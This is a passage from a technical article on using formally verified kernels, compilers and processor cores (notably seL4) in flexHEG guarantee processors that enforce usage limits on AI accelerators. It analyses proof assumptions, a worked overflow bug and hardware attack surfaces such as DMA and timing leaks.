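# Formally verified kernels and processor cores for AI chip governance

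## What a guarantee processor must do, and what a proof about it can say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to establish that a program or circuit behaves as a precise description requires. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and processors. Since 2024 it has also come up in AI governance proposals to build rules about the use of AI chips into the hardware itself. Under these proposals, a small trusted processor sits beside or inside each AI accelerator, which is the chip that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models, most often a graphics processor (GPU). The small processor checks what the accelerator is doing and can sign evidence about that work or stop it.

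A limit of this sort is only as reliable as the software and circuits that enforce it, and one exploitable bug could disable it on every chip of the same design. People therefore point to components that come with machine-checked proofs: seL4, a small operating-system kernel; CHERI, a processor extension that protects memory; processor cores based on the open RISC-V standard; and compilers. How much these proofs help depends on what the small processor has to do.

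### The flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set it out in August 2024, and a longer interim report appeared the same month. A three-part series commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in April 2025. The small processor is called the "secure processor" in the 2024 papers and the "guarantee processor" from 2025 on.

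*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the accelerator, all its memory and the guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and some of the accelerator's internal state. It also holds a private key for signing claims, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The owner can share such a claim without revealing anything else about the model.

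Some owners might use the device only to produce this kind of evidence, in which case it blocks nothing. A usage limit needs enforcement, which requires more of the design, because the risk of detection does not deter an owner who has decided to break an agreement openly.

Enforcement depends on the interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) make it the only route by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so that the guarantee processor can monitor the flow and halt it. This removes the need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals, which manufacturers mostly keep secret. The interlock could be a block on the accelerator's own die, a chiplet next to it, part of the memory stack, or a separate network device. For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface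 controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider cluster and which operators can already replace with another manufacturer's. But a network controller can directly monitor only the traffic that passes through it. To monitor anything else, it would have to read the accelerator's memory by direct memory access (DMA), without going through a processor.

The enclosure is meant to counter attackers who have physical access to the device. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows afterwards that somebody opened it. When the sensors in a tamper-responsive enclosure detect a breach, it wipes the secret keys and, if configured to do so, permanently disables the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. In the 2025 overview, the tamper-response circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

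Rules change, so the guarantee processor must accept new firmware, but only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode, the processor hashes the firmware, skips signatures from anyone who is not on the list or has already been counted, verifies the rest, and accepts the update once it has found *k* valid signatures. An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold for later updates. To prevent owners from continuing to run an old version, the device can require a new licence every few months, with each licence stating the lowest firmware version that may still run.

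The guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, cryptography that does not leak its keys through timing or power use, and enough speed to recheck samples of the accelerator's work.

Even this outline is provisional. In the interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) call it "one of several options". The others include new firmware for existing accelerators, a block inside the accelerator chip, a bolt-on device that monitors power use, and controls in network switches. They leave the processor's architecture open and ask whether there is any good reason not to use three FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) that vote on each decision.

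### Formal verification in the proposals

A guarantee processor would attract unusual attackers. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that openly breaks a treaty and sets thousands of experts to work on its own devices. If they find a vulnerability in the firmware, the same exploit may work on the state's entire fleet of chips, whereas they would have to break open enclosures one device at a time. This is a good reason to want more than careful testing for the software. The flexHEG papers contain surprisingly little on the subject.

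The August 2024 memo does not mention formal verification. The main text of the interim report mentions it twice. One mention is in a footnote to the requirement that the secure processor have no exploitable flaws or debugging logic: "Formal verification may be useful here." The other is in a table of technical objectives, where Petrie and colleagues write that red-teaming, formal verification and bug bounties "can help identify flaws". Treating proof as a way to find bugs slightly understates its value. A finished proof excludes a whole class of faults if its assumptions hold, whereas a bug bounty that finds nothing does not show that there are no faults.

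The 2025 technical report mentions formal verification only twice, in passing. It says that security logic on Nvidia's own on-chip controllers "appears to be formally verified" and that some complex components "resist formal verification methods". To build trust in the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design, so that auditors can compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, or running the guarantee logic on FPGAs. They also suggest buying processors from several manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them, and comparing the outputs. This comparison can reveal a backdoor in one manufacturer's hardware but not a fault in the program, because every processor would give the same wrong answer. They mention OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, as a possible base for a new design.

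The most explicit passage in the series is in its part on diplomacy, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which names OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra, an open security block for data-centre chips, as promising examples that "might directly be used". Aarne and Petrie think the guarantee processor's firmware, software and logical design are well suited to checking after the fact, while physical defences are "much less amenable to formal verification". Davidad was more confident in the talk *flexHEG*, saying that software without exploitable bugs is clearly possible and that the physical side is more doubtful. He said the software needs development work "like adding Nvidia drivers to seL4 and formally verifying them".

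Dalrymple's original concept called for a device "free of any software bugs", with a ruleset that would also restrict all later rulesets. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, gave this up for early versions. Restricting future updates would require a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can patch, and they judged it "quite difficult to get the firmware perfectly correct initially". An unpatchable layer would probably benefit most from a proof, but they do not propose one.

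Later accounts do not take this further. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists the same four components (processor, enclosure, updates, interlock) and asks for auditability and open development, but not for proofs. A review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), repeats the recommendation to use OpenTitan or Caliptra for public auditability, and concludes that the level of resistance governance would need still "requires R&D".

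seL4, CHERI, the verified RISC-V cores and the verified compilers are candidates for a guarantee processor, but there is no agreed design that includes them. Neither CHERI nor a verified compiler appears in the 2025 overview or the technical report. Some of these components may be adopted through OpenTitan. lowRISC, the not-for-profit company that hosts OpenTitan, says in its announcement *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* that the current chip, Earl Grey, is in mass production. It says the successor will add CHERI and that work on the open design will continue into the first half of 2027.

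### From the rule to the silicon

A proof concerns a description of a system at some level of detail, and a computer has several such descriptions, one below the other. Take a very simple usage limit, the budget counter: a program on the guarantee processor that permits work only while the operations counted on one chip stay within a fixed total. From top to bottom, it exists as:

1. The rule, in the words of an agreement. This chip may perform at most so many operations under its present authorisation.
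2. The program source, in a language such as C or Rust. The count is now a variable of a fixed size, and "may perform" has become an if-statement.
3. The machine code, which a compiler makes from the source. On a 32-bit RISC-V processor a single addition of two 64-bit numbers turns into four instructions.
4. The instruction set, or ISA, the contract between software and processor: what each machine instruction does. RISC-V's add instruction drops any carry out of the top bit and reports no error.
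5. The register-transfer level, or RTL, which describes the circuit as registers and the logic between them. Several instructions may be in progress here at once, and the circuit has to produce the same results as if they had run one after another.
6. The gates, which design tools generate from the RTL.
7. The silicon, with its voltages and manufacturing faults.

Mistakes can enter at every level. The programmer may misread the rule, the compiler may mistranslate the program, the circuit may depart from the ISA, and the manufactured chip may differ from the design. A proof at one level does not rule out faults at lower levels. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack at the lowest level, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage just as the processor checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can pass even if the program,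 the ISA and the circuit design have no errors.

The candidates belong to different levels. seL4 is software, and its proofs extend from an abstract description of the kernel down towards machine code. Verified compilers cover the step from source to machine code. CHERI changes the ISA. Engineers have compared the RTL of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with a version of CHERI, with the ISA.

### Specifications, refinement and the tools of proof

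Before anyone can prove something about the budget counter, somebody has to write a specification, which states mathematically what the counter should do. The specification can be wrong even if the proof is flawless. For instance, if it covers only floating-point operations, a program can satisfy it and still allow unlimited integer arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne list errors of this type, in which the device misclassifies a workload, as a separate line of attack from firmware vulnerabilities such as buffer overflows.

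Refinement links the levels. A lower-level description refines a higher-level one if the higher one allows every behaviour of the lower. If B(*x*) is the set of behaviours of *x*, a program P refines a specification S when B(P) ⊆ B(S). A proof of functional correctness shows that an implementation refines its specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows. Refinement is transitive, so if the machine code refines the source and the source refines the specification, the machine code also refines the specification. This requires both proofs to use the same description of the source.

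A program that refuses all work refines the budget specification, since a chip that does nothing never exceeds an upper limit. If the chip must also be usable, that has to be added as a further requirement. The set B contains only what the description includes, so if the description leaves out timing, a proof of refinement gives no assurance that cryptographic keys do not leak through timing.

The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. For a proof about the budget counter's source code, that includes the compiler, the processor, the boot code, and whatever reports the operation counts. A proof about a lower layer of the stack can remove items from this list, but it tends to add others, such as the hardware model that the new proof uses.

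A proof assistant is a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows by fixed rules of logic. The main ones are Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. These theorems can cover every input and runs of any length, but someone has to find the proof, which often takes a lot of work.

Model checking takes less human effort. The tool automatically searches the states of a design for one that violates a stated property, and if it finds one, it returns the sequence of steps that leads there. An unbounded search that covers all reachable states and finds no violation amounts to a proof. A bounded search covers only runs up to a certain number of steps, so it misses faults that take longer to appear.

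### The budget counter and its theorem

Suppose the limit is 10^21 operations per chip. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's H100 accelerator at 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit integer operations per second, so a chip running at full speed would reach the limit in about 505,000 seconds, a little under six days. Their example of a cap on a whole workload is 10^26 operations, which 100,000 chips with this limit could perform together.

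Their own scheme for clusters is more elaborate. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose results could have reached it, because a single running total would count work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and returns it with the label "3,000", the first chip would arrive at 5,000. The budget counter avoids the problem by looking at one chip only. A natural first version, with the count in a 64-bit variable, is this:

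```
on a request for n operations:
    sum = counter + n       (64-bit addition)
    if sum <= LIMIT:        (LIMIT = 10^21, stored in 128 bits)
        counter = sum
        permit the work
    else:
        refuse
```

The program has a bug that is easy to miss when reading the code and that a test with a small limit would not catch. Its 64-bit counter can hold numbers only up to 2^64 − 1, about 1.8 × 10^19, which an H100 reaches after about 2.6 hours. The next addition wraps the counter round to a number near zero, exactly as the ISA prescribes. The limit is 54 times larger than the largest number the counter can hold, so the comparison is always true and the program never refuses. After six days, when the work should stop, the counter has wrapped 54 times and stands at about 3.9 × 10^18.

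The proof should show that permitted work never exceeds the limit. Let G be the sum of *n* over all requests the program has permitted since its last authorised reset. G is a whole number with no maximum size, and it exists only in the proof. The theorem is that G ≤ 10^21 at all times.

The standard way to prove such a statement is to find an invariant, something true at the start that every step preserves. The obvious choice is

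counter = G and G ≤ LIMIT.

At the start both numbers are zero. Suppose that the invariant holds and a request for *n* arrives. If the program refuses, nothing changes. If it permits the work, the true total becomes G + *n*, and the test has established that sum ≤ LIMIT. It remains to show that sum = G + *n*. However, the machine computes the sum as (counter + *n*) mod 2^64, which equals G + *n* only if counter + *n* is less than 2^64. This condition remains an open goal in the proof assistant, and nothing in the program helps to prove it. The invariant only keeps the counter below 10^21, which is far too weak, and *n* has no bound tighter than its own 64 bits. The condition fails, for example, when counter = 2^64 − 1 and *n* = 1, which gives a sum of 0.

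A weaker invariant, that the counter and G leave the same remainder when divided by 2^64, is true but useless for enforcement.

A bounded model check might have missed the fault. If the model caps each request at one second of work, the true total first exceeds the limit after about 505,000 requests, so a search through the first few hundred finds nothing wrong.

The simplest fix is a wider counter. Petrie and Aarne reserve 12 bytes (96 bits) for each count in their log, which an H100 would need more than a million years to fill. That is enough in practice, but the proof must still show that counter + *n* cannot wrap, even if a malformed request carries an enormous *n*. Rewriting the test as *n* <= LIMIT − counter lets the proof show this. The invariant keeps the counter at or below LIMIT, so the subtraction cannot go below zero. Any *n* that passes the test leaves the new total at or below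 LIMIT, which fits in 96 bits. The induction therefore holds for every possible *n*.

Another repair keeps the 64 bits and counts in units of a billion operations, which makes the budget 10^12 units. If the program rounds down, an owner can send any number of requests for 999,999,999 operations, each of which counts as zero, so the proof fails. It succeeds if the program rounds up.

An authorised update can replace the program, and the old theorem then no longer applies. Smaller changes need not have this effect. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority of the signing parties could approve changes to a parameter file within a set range. If the proof treats LIMIT as any number below 2^96, it covers every fixed value in that range. But if the parties lower LIMIT during use to below what a chip has already used, LIMIT − counter would be negative, so the unsigned subtraction wraps to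 a huge number and the program permits almost anything. An attempted proof would also fail, because the change breaks the invariant that the counter is at most LIMIT. The program needs an extra test that refuses all work in this case. The theorem also needs new wording, because no program can undo work that it permitted under the old limit.

Even the repaired theorem covers only the numbers that reach the program, and it rests on three assumptions. The first is that each *n* is at least as large as the work the accelerator then does. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether these figures would come from the accelerator's performance counters, from scanning its code or from estimates based on power use. The second is that the count survives a loss of power, but in their cluster scheme every session starts from zero after a restart. The third is that no other software on the guarantee processor,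 such as a network driver or the code that parses updates, can write to the counter's memory. An operating-system kernel is responsible for keeping programs out of each other's memory.

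## The seL4 microkernel

An operating-system kernel is the software that runs with full control of the processor. It programs the memory management unit (MMU), the hardware that translates a program's addresses into physical ones and blocks the program from accessing memory outside its own. In most systems the kernel also contains file systems, network protocols and device drivers, and an exploitable fault in any of them can expose all memory, including the budget counter. Drivers account for about 70% of the kernel code in Linux, according to *Research on Device Drivers* by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that created seL4.

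A microkernel leaves out almost all of what a conventional kernel contains. seL4 provides threads, separate address spaces and message passing, and the rest of the system runs on top of it as ordinary programs. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two drivers that stay inside the kernel, one for the timer and one for the interrupt controller. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of verified code, which is small enough to prove correct.

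### Kernel capabilities

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, only if it has a capability for that object. A capability is a token, stored in the kernel's memory, that grants particular rights over one object. Programs refer to their capabilities by slot number, much as Unix programs refer to their open files by number. They cannot forge a capability because the token never leaves the kernel.

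The firmware of a guarantee processor could consist of four programs running on seL4. A rule checker holds the budget counter. An interlock driver collects requests from the accelerator's data path and returns the answers. An update handler parses new firmware and checks its signatures, and a network driver carries licences and signed claims in and out.

When a request for *n* operations arrives, the interlock driver calls the kernel and gives the slot number of a message channel. The kernel looks up the slot, checks that the capability there includes the right to send, copies *n* to the rule checker and wakes it. The capability can also carry an identifying number that the sender cannot change, so the rule checker can identify which program sent the request. The driver has no capability for the page that holds the counter, so no slot number it gives can lead to that page, and the MMU blocks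 direct writes to it.

Suppose an attacker exploits a buffer overflow in the network driver to run their own code there. In a kernel with built-in drivers, the attacker would control the counter. On seL4, they would have only the network driver's capabilities. They could drop licences or send nonsense to the other programs, but they could not change the count.

Capabilities also control the memory for the kernel's own records. After start-up, seL4 does not allocate memory by itself. The first program receives capabilities for all free memory and divides it among the others, and any kernel objects a program creates use memory from its own share. A compromised driver therefore cannot exhaust the kernel's memory and bring down the rule checker.

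### From the specification to the C code

The proofs connect four descriptions of the kernel, each written in or translated into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The security properties are at the top. The abstract specification comes next and describes what each kernel call does without specifying how. The executable specification below it adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is at the bottom.

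The scheduler shows the difference between the levels. In the original abstract specification, it could pick any thread that was ready to run. The executable specification has a queue of threads for each priority and picks the first thread in the highest-priority queue that is not empty. In C these queues are linked lists, and the proof has to show that no sequence of kernel calls can corrupt their pointers.

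Each step down is a refinement proof. It starts with a relation *R* between the states of the two levels, for instance that the linked list in memory contains the same threads as the queue in the level above. The proof then shows that if *R*(*a*, *c*) holds and the lower level moves from *c* to *c*′, the upper level can move from *a* to some *a*′ for which *R*(*a*′, *c*′) holds. By induction, every run of the C code corresponds to a run that the specification allows. Many of these steps are valid only if the kernel's state is well formed, so the engineers also had to prove invariants, such as that every capability refers to an existing object of the right type.

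According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team completed the proof of seL4's functional correctness in the Isabelle proof assistant on 29 July 2009. This made seL4 the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that covered its source code. For some configurations, a separate automatic check extends the result to the compiled machine code.

Functional correctness alone does not establish that the kernel is secure, because the specification might allow something harmful. The security theorems address this possibility, starting from a policy that sorts all programs and objects into groups and lists what each group may do to the others.

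Integrity limits what can change. Let *s* be the running program, and σ and σ′ the states before and after a step. For every object *o*:

σ(*o*) ≠ σ′(*o*) ⟹ the policy allows *s* to modify *o*.

*seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (RISC-V International, 2021) explains that user code cannot write to memory without a capability to write there, "nor will the kernel perform such a write on the user's behalf". The integrity theorem applies only if the initial distribution of capabilities fits the access-control policy. The proof also shows that later kernel calls cannot extend anyone's authority beyond that policy.

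In these proofs, availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources. RISC-V International points out that for memory, availability follows from integrity, since a program without authority over an object cannot take it away from another program. This does not guarantee that every program gets enough processor time.

Confidentiality is harder to state because it compares two runs. Two states σ and τ are equivalent for group *d*, written σ ~*d* τ, if they agree on everything the policy lets *d* observe. The theorem is that if σ ~*d* τ and the system takes the same step from both, then the resulting states satisfy σ′ ~*d* τ′. For example, if two runs differ only in the value of a secret key, and the policy allows no information to flow from the key to a driver, the driver observes the same thing in both.

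Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality. If a specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread, an implementation that picks according to the bits of a secret key still refines it, and the order in which threads run reveals the key. To prove confidentiality, the seL4 team first had to remove observable free choices from the abstract specification.

A guarantee processor must also send signed claims, and each signature depends on the key. The policy must therefore allow information to flow from the signing program to the network driver. The theorem does not limit what flows along that path, so the secrecy of the key depends on the signing program and its cryptography.

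### What is proved at the end of 2026

seL4 runs on several processor architectures with many build options, and each proof applies only to particular combinations. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, with later results added.

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
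| Arm, 32-bit, as hypervisor | yes | no | no | no |
| Arm, 64-bit, as hypervisor | yes | yes | yes (August 2026) | no |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes, except fast path | yes | yes | yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, MCS | yes (June 2026) | no | no | no |
| Arm, 64-bit, MCS | in progress | no | no | no |
| x86, 64-bit | yes, except fast path | no | no | no |

A hypervisor is a kernel that can run whole operating systems as guests. The fast path is a separately optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages. The RISC-V results other than MCS date from 2020 and 2021. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced that the machine code had been checked, and *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (seL4 Foundation, 2021) announced that the security proofs were complete.

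The two new entries come from Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification. It finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August, with funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (Proofcraft, 2026). The proof was difficult because the kernel loads the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units into physical registers, where they can remain after it switches to another program. Proofcraft needed new techniques to prove that nothing leaks this way.

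In June, Proofcraft proved the C code of seL4's mixed-criticality configuration (MCS) correct on RISC-V. MCS is the largest addition to seL4 since the original proof. It lets the kernel allocate processor time through capabilities. For example, a thread can receive two milliseconds in every ten, and the kernel stops it when it has used that time. In the standard configuration, a high-priority driver stuck in a loop can prevent the rule checker from ever running. MCS can prevent this, which matters if the interlock must receive an answer by a deadline.

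At the end of 2026, seL4's proofs of integrity and confidentiality do not cover its MCS configuration, which can limit each driver's processor time, on any architecture. A designer must therefore choose between those limits and the proofs.

seL4's older domain scheduler, which gives each group of programs fixed time slices, has security proofs. They cover confidentiality between groups, but not between threads in the same group. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single fixed schedule into the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) added a call to load schedules at run time, and Proofcraft verified it. A guarantee processor could use one schedule while it starts up and checks its firmware, then switch to shorter slices so that the rule checker answers requests sooner.

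Meeting a deadline also depends on how long the kernel itself can take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the group once established verified upper bounds on the duration of every kernel operation on an old Arm processor, the ARM11. The group is now redoing this analysis for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V.

All the proofs assume one processor core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis 2024, slides) describes seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel, but "only when running on a single core". The proofs treat each kernel call as running from start to finish without interference, but on several cores another call can change the same data halfway through. seL4 has a multicore version with a single lock that allows only one core to run kernel code at a time, but nobody has verified it and users have found defects in it.

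The current plan avoids the problem by running a separate copy of the kernel on each core, with its own share of memory. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a fixed arrangement of this kind. This design may also be faster. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reports that the lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. The budget counter needs only one core, but a guarantee processor that also rechecks samples of the accelerator's work might need several.

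### The assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. Several concern kernel code that the proofs do not cover.

About 340 lines of the Arm version are in assembly language. They handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware, and the proofs assume that they are correct. The proofs also assume that the kernel has been loaded properly and starts in a consistent state, so they do not cover roughly 1,200 lines of boot code. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but not down to C. On a guarantee processor, the code that checks the firmware's signature runs before the kernel does and would need a separate argument that it is correct.

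The proofs also don't model the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, or its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recently used address translations. They assume that the kernel manages both correctly. If the kernel takes a page away from a program but the old translation stays in the TLB, the program can still reach the page.

The kernel's own reads and writes go through the MMU, so a mistake in the virtual memory translation tables could change what they do. The proof assumes that memory behaves ordinarily while the kernel runs, and justifies this by proving that the kernel meets a set of conditions. Isabelle does not check that the set is complete, so, as the seL4 Foundation puts it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

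The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, has not been tampered with and stays within its operating conditions. An attacker who disturbs the supply voltage violates this assumption. The seL4 Foundation separately names two assumptions about the proof method, that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checks this particular proof correctly, and considers both very unlikely to be false.

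The defects found in seL4 have mostly been in code that its proofs do not cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, users have found no violation of functional correctness in verified code since 2009, but they have found small defects in every category of unverified code, even in verified configurations. This is the developers' own account, but the kernel and its proofs have been open source since 2014, so anyone could contradict it.

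The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes two faults in code that the proofs assume to be correct. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority over memory could keep an outdated capability to a page it had already unmapped and ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, and crashed. This fault was present in every earlier version. It affected even the configuration with the most complete set of proofs, because those proofs assume that cache maintenance works. The other fault let one guest operating system overwrite a register value belonging to another.

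If the interlock lets work through by default, such a kernel crash removes the usage limit, even though every theorem about seL4 still holds. If the interlock blocks all work unless it keeps receiving permission, the crash stops the accelerator.

The later release 17.0.0 followed an audit of the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. A state trying to defeat its own guarantee processors would search the same code for flaws, because it would know from the published list where a search cannot succeed.

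### Direct memory access

The assumption most relevant to a guarantee processor is that only the processor and its MMU access memory. Many devices break this assumption. Copying every byte from a network card that receives thousands of packets a second would keep the processor busy, so the card writes the packets into memory itself. The driver gives the device a physical address, a length and a direction, and the device then transfers the data without going through the processor's MMU.

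This undermines isolation even though no program ever exceeds its capabilities. Suppose the interlock driver has no access to the page with the counter, but can write to the control registers of a device that uses DMA. An attacker who takes over the driver can enter the counter's physical address as the destination and have the device write zeros there, which resets the count. With a different address, the attacker could overwrite the kernel.

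In this case the device does what its driver tells it, so a correct driver is enough to prevent the attack. An accelerator is a harder problem because it has its own DMA engines and runs code that its owner chooses. If it shares a bus with the guarantee processor and can start transfers, its owner can try to direct one at the counter without going through the driver, so verifying the driver does not help.

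The usual protection is an IOMMU, which translates the addresses a device uses and blocks those outside an approved region, as the MMU does for programs. The kernel could use it to restrict the accelerator to a one-megabyte buffer, for example. seL4 can operate IOMMUs on some platforms, but according to the *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes them into account. Gernot Heiser of UNSW lists a "clean model for IOMMU support" among the group's current work.

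Even with a perfect IOMMU, a device can change the contents of the buffer it shares with the update handler. If the handler checks the signatures on new firmware in the buffer and then installs it from there, the device can replace the firmware between the two steps and get unsigned code onto the guarantee processor. Before checking the firmware, the handler has to either copy it into private memory or withdraw the device's access to the buffer and make sure the IOMMU has discarded its old translations.

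Another option is to give no device direct access to the guarantee processor's memory. The interlock could put each request in a small register for the processor to read. This satisfies the assumption because it uses no DMA, but it limits speed. A processor that copies eight bytes per cycle at one gigahertz moves at most eight gigabytes a second, while an H100 can exchange about 64 gigabytes a second with its host in each direction. The slower rate is enough for the budget counter, which needs only a few bytes per request, but a guarantee processor that has to inspect the data itself would probably need DMA together with an IOMMU.

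The seL4 Foundation warns that on some architectures, a driver can cause a failure that halts the system if it writes to a read-only device register. It says that such drivers need to be verified, or that a verified component needs to check each access.

Research on verified drivers has advanced, though mostly for network hardware. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (Haglund and Guanciale, 2022) presents a general model of DMA controllers and a method for proving under which conditions their transfers stay within permitted memory. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Gus O'Hanley of Galois described verifying an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from its datasheet and replace seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications, so the result depends on the datasheet's accuracy and is not connected to the kernel's own proofs.

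Liam Murphy of UNSW noted at the same summit that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's project, which uses an open-source RISC-V chip, instead derives a device's specification from its circuit description and proves that the circuit meets that specification. The drivers are written in Pancake, a language that UNSW designed to make low-level code easier to verify. Because the method requires the circuit description, it would suit an interlock with a published design but not an accelerator whose maker keeps the circuit secret.

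### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem covers information stored in the memory and registers that the model includes, but it does not cover timing. If the signing program uses its key to decide which table entries to read, each read brings an entry into the cache and pushes out something else. When the network driver runs next on the same core, it can time its own memory accesses, see which have become slower and work out parts of the key. This can happen without either program reading the other's memory and without contradicting the theorem.

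Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms against information leaks through timing. The kernel divides the shared cache so that programs in different domains never use the same part. On each switch between domains, it clears the state that it cannot divide, such as the small caches within the core. Clearing takes longer when there is more data to write back, and this delay would reveal information about the previous domain, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next one. The hardware must provide a way to clear all of the state that the kernel cannot divide.

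UNSW has built and tested these mechanisms, but the proof is not finished. At the 2026 summit, Rob Sison reported a new approach to verifying a key part of time protection down to the C code. Earlier attempts had broken many of seL4's existing proofs, and the new approach removes the main cause. Sison's group has also built message channels for a RISC-V research platform. The channels are meant to carry information in one direction only, without leaking anything back through timing.

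For the budget counter, a timing leak is less serious than a stray write, because the count isn't secret from the owner and checking a firmware signature requires only public keys. If a leak exposed the key the chip uses to sign claims about what it has done, the owner could forge those claims but could not raise the chip's limit. That matters for any agreement that relies on such claims as evidence.

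### HACMS

The best-known field test of seL4 was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and a US Army truck. A red team of professional attackers had taken over the original versions with little difficulty.

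On the helicopter, seL4 ran on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer. The engineers put non-critical software, such as the code for a camera, into a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4. They then gave the red team the source code, six weeks and full administrator rights inside that virtual machine, which attackers would normally have to break in to get. The red team could damage the Linux system but could not get out of it or interfere with the functions needed for flight.

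DARPA brought a drone to the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021 and invited participants to steal it. All the attacks failed (Heiser, 2022, *The seL4 Report*).

The helicopter trial resembles the case of a guarantee processor with a compromised network driver, and it is good evidence that this kind of isolation works outside a laboratory. It also shows that engineers can add seL4 to an existing system and move the old software into a virtual machine. But the programme also replaced much other code, in some cases with code written in languages that exclude common memory errors, so the result cannot be credited to seL4 alone. Six weeks of software attacks are also a mild test compared with attacks by thousands of experts who own the device, can open it and have years to try.

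### The budget counter on seL4

The theorem about the repaired counter assumes that no other software on the guarantee processor can write to the counter's memory. seL4's integrity theorem guarantees this if the policy lets only the rule checker modify the counter's page. Every step taken by another program *s* then leaves the counter unchanged, so σ′(counter) = σ(counter). The network driver therefore cannot break the invariant counter = *G*, even if an attacker has replaced all of the driver's code.

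This holds only if capabilities are distributed correctly at start-up. One extra capability can give a driver access to the counter, and the kernel will then allow that access. seL4 has a language for describing the intended distribution and a program that sets it up. The proof that the result matches the description is complete for 32-bit Arm, and Proofcraft has started on it for 64-bit Arm.

The update handler needs particular attention because it must be able to replace the rule checker. The policy must allow that write, and the integrity theorem does not rule out any write that the policy allows. An error in the handler's signature-counting code could therefore let an owner install a rule checker that enforces no limit. The handler can be split into a large program that parses incoming data and a small one that checks signatures and installs updates, but the small one remains in the trusted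 computing base until somebody verifies it.

seL4 would also run the first version of the counter, with its 64-bit overflow, without complaint. Nor does it establish that the reported *n* covers the accelerator's work, because to the kernel a message is only a string of bits. For the count to survive a loss of power, the rule checker would have to save it somewhere that the owner cannot reset.

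## Verified compilers and checked machine code

The proof for the repaired budget counter covers its source code, but a processor runs machine code. If the compiler mistranslates the program, the limit can fail even though the source and its proof are correct.

### A wrong comparison

One version of the counter has 64 bits, counts in units of a billion operations, and has a limit of 10^12 units. It permits a request for *n* units if *n* <= LIMIT − counter, and then adds *n* to the counter. All these numbers are unsigned, so they range from 0 to 2^64 − 1.

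On a 64-bit RISC-V processor, the compiler can put LIMIT − counter in a register, then use a branch instruction to jump to the refusal code if this difference is less than *n*. RISC-V has two branch-if-less-than instructions, whose encodings differ in a single bit. `bltu` compares unsigned numbers, while `blt` compares signed ones and so treats any number whose top bit is 1 as negative.

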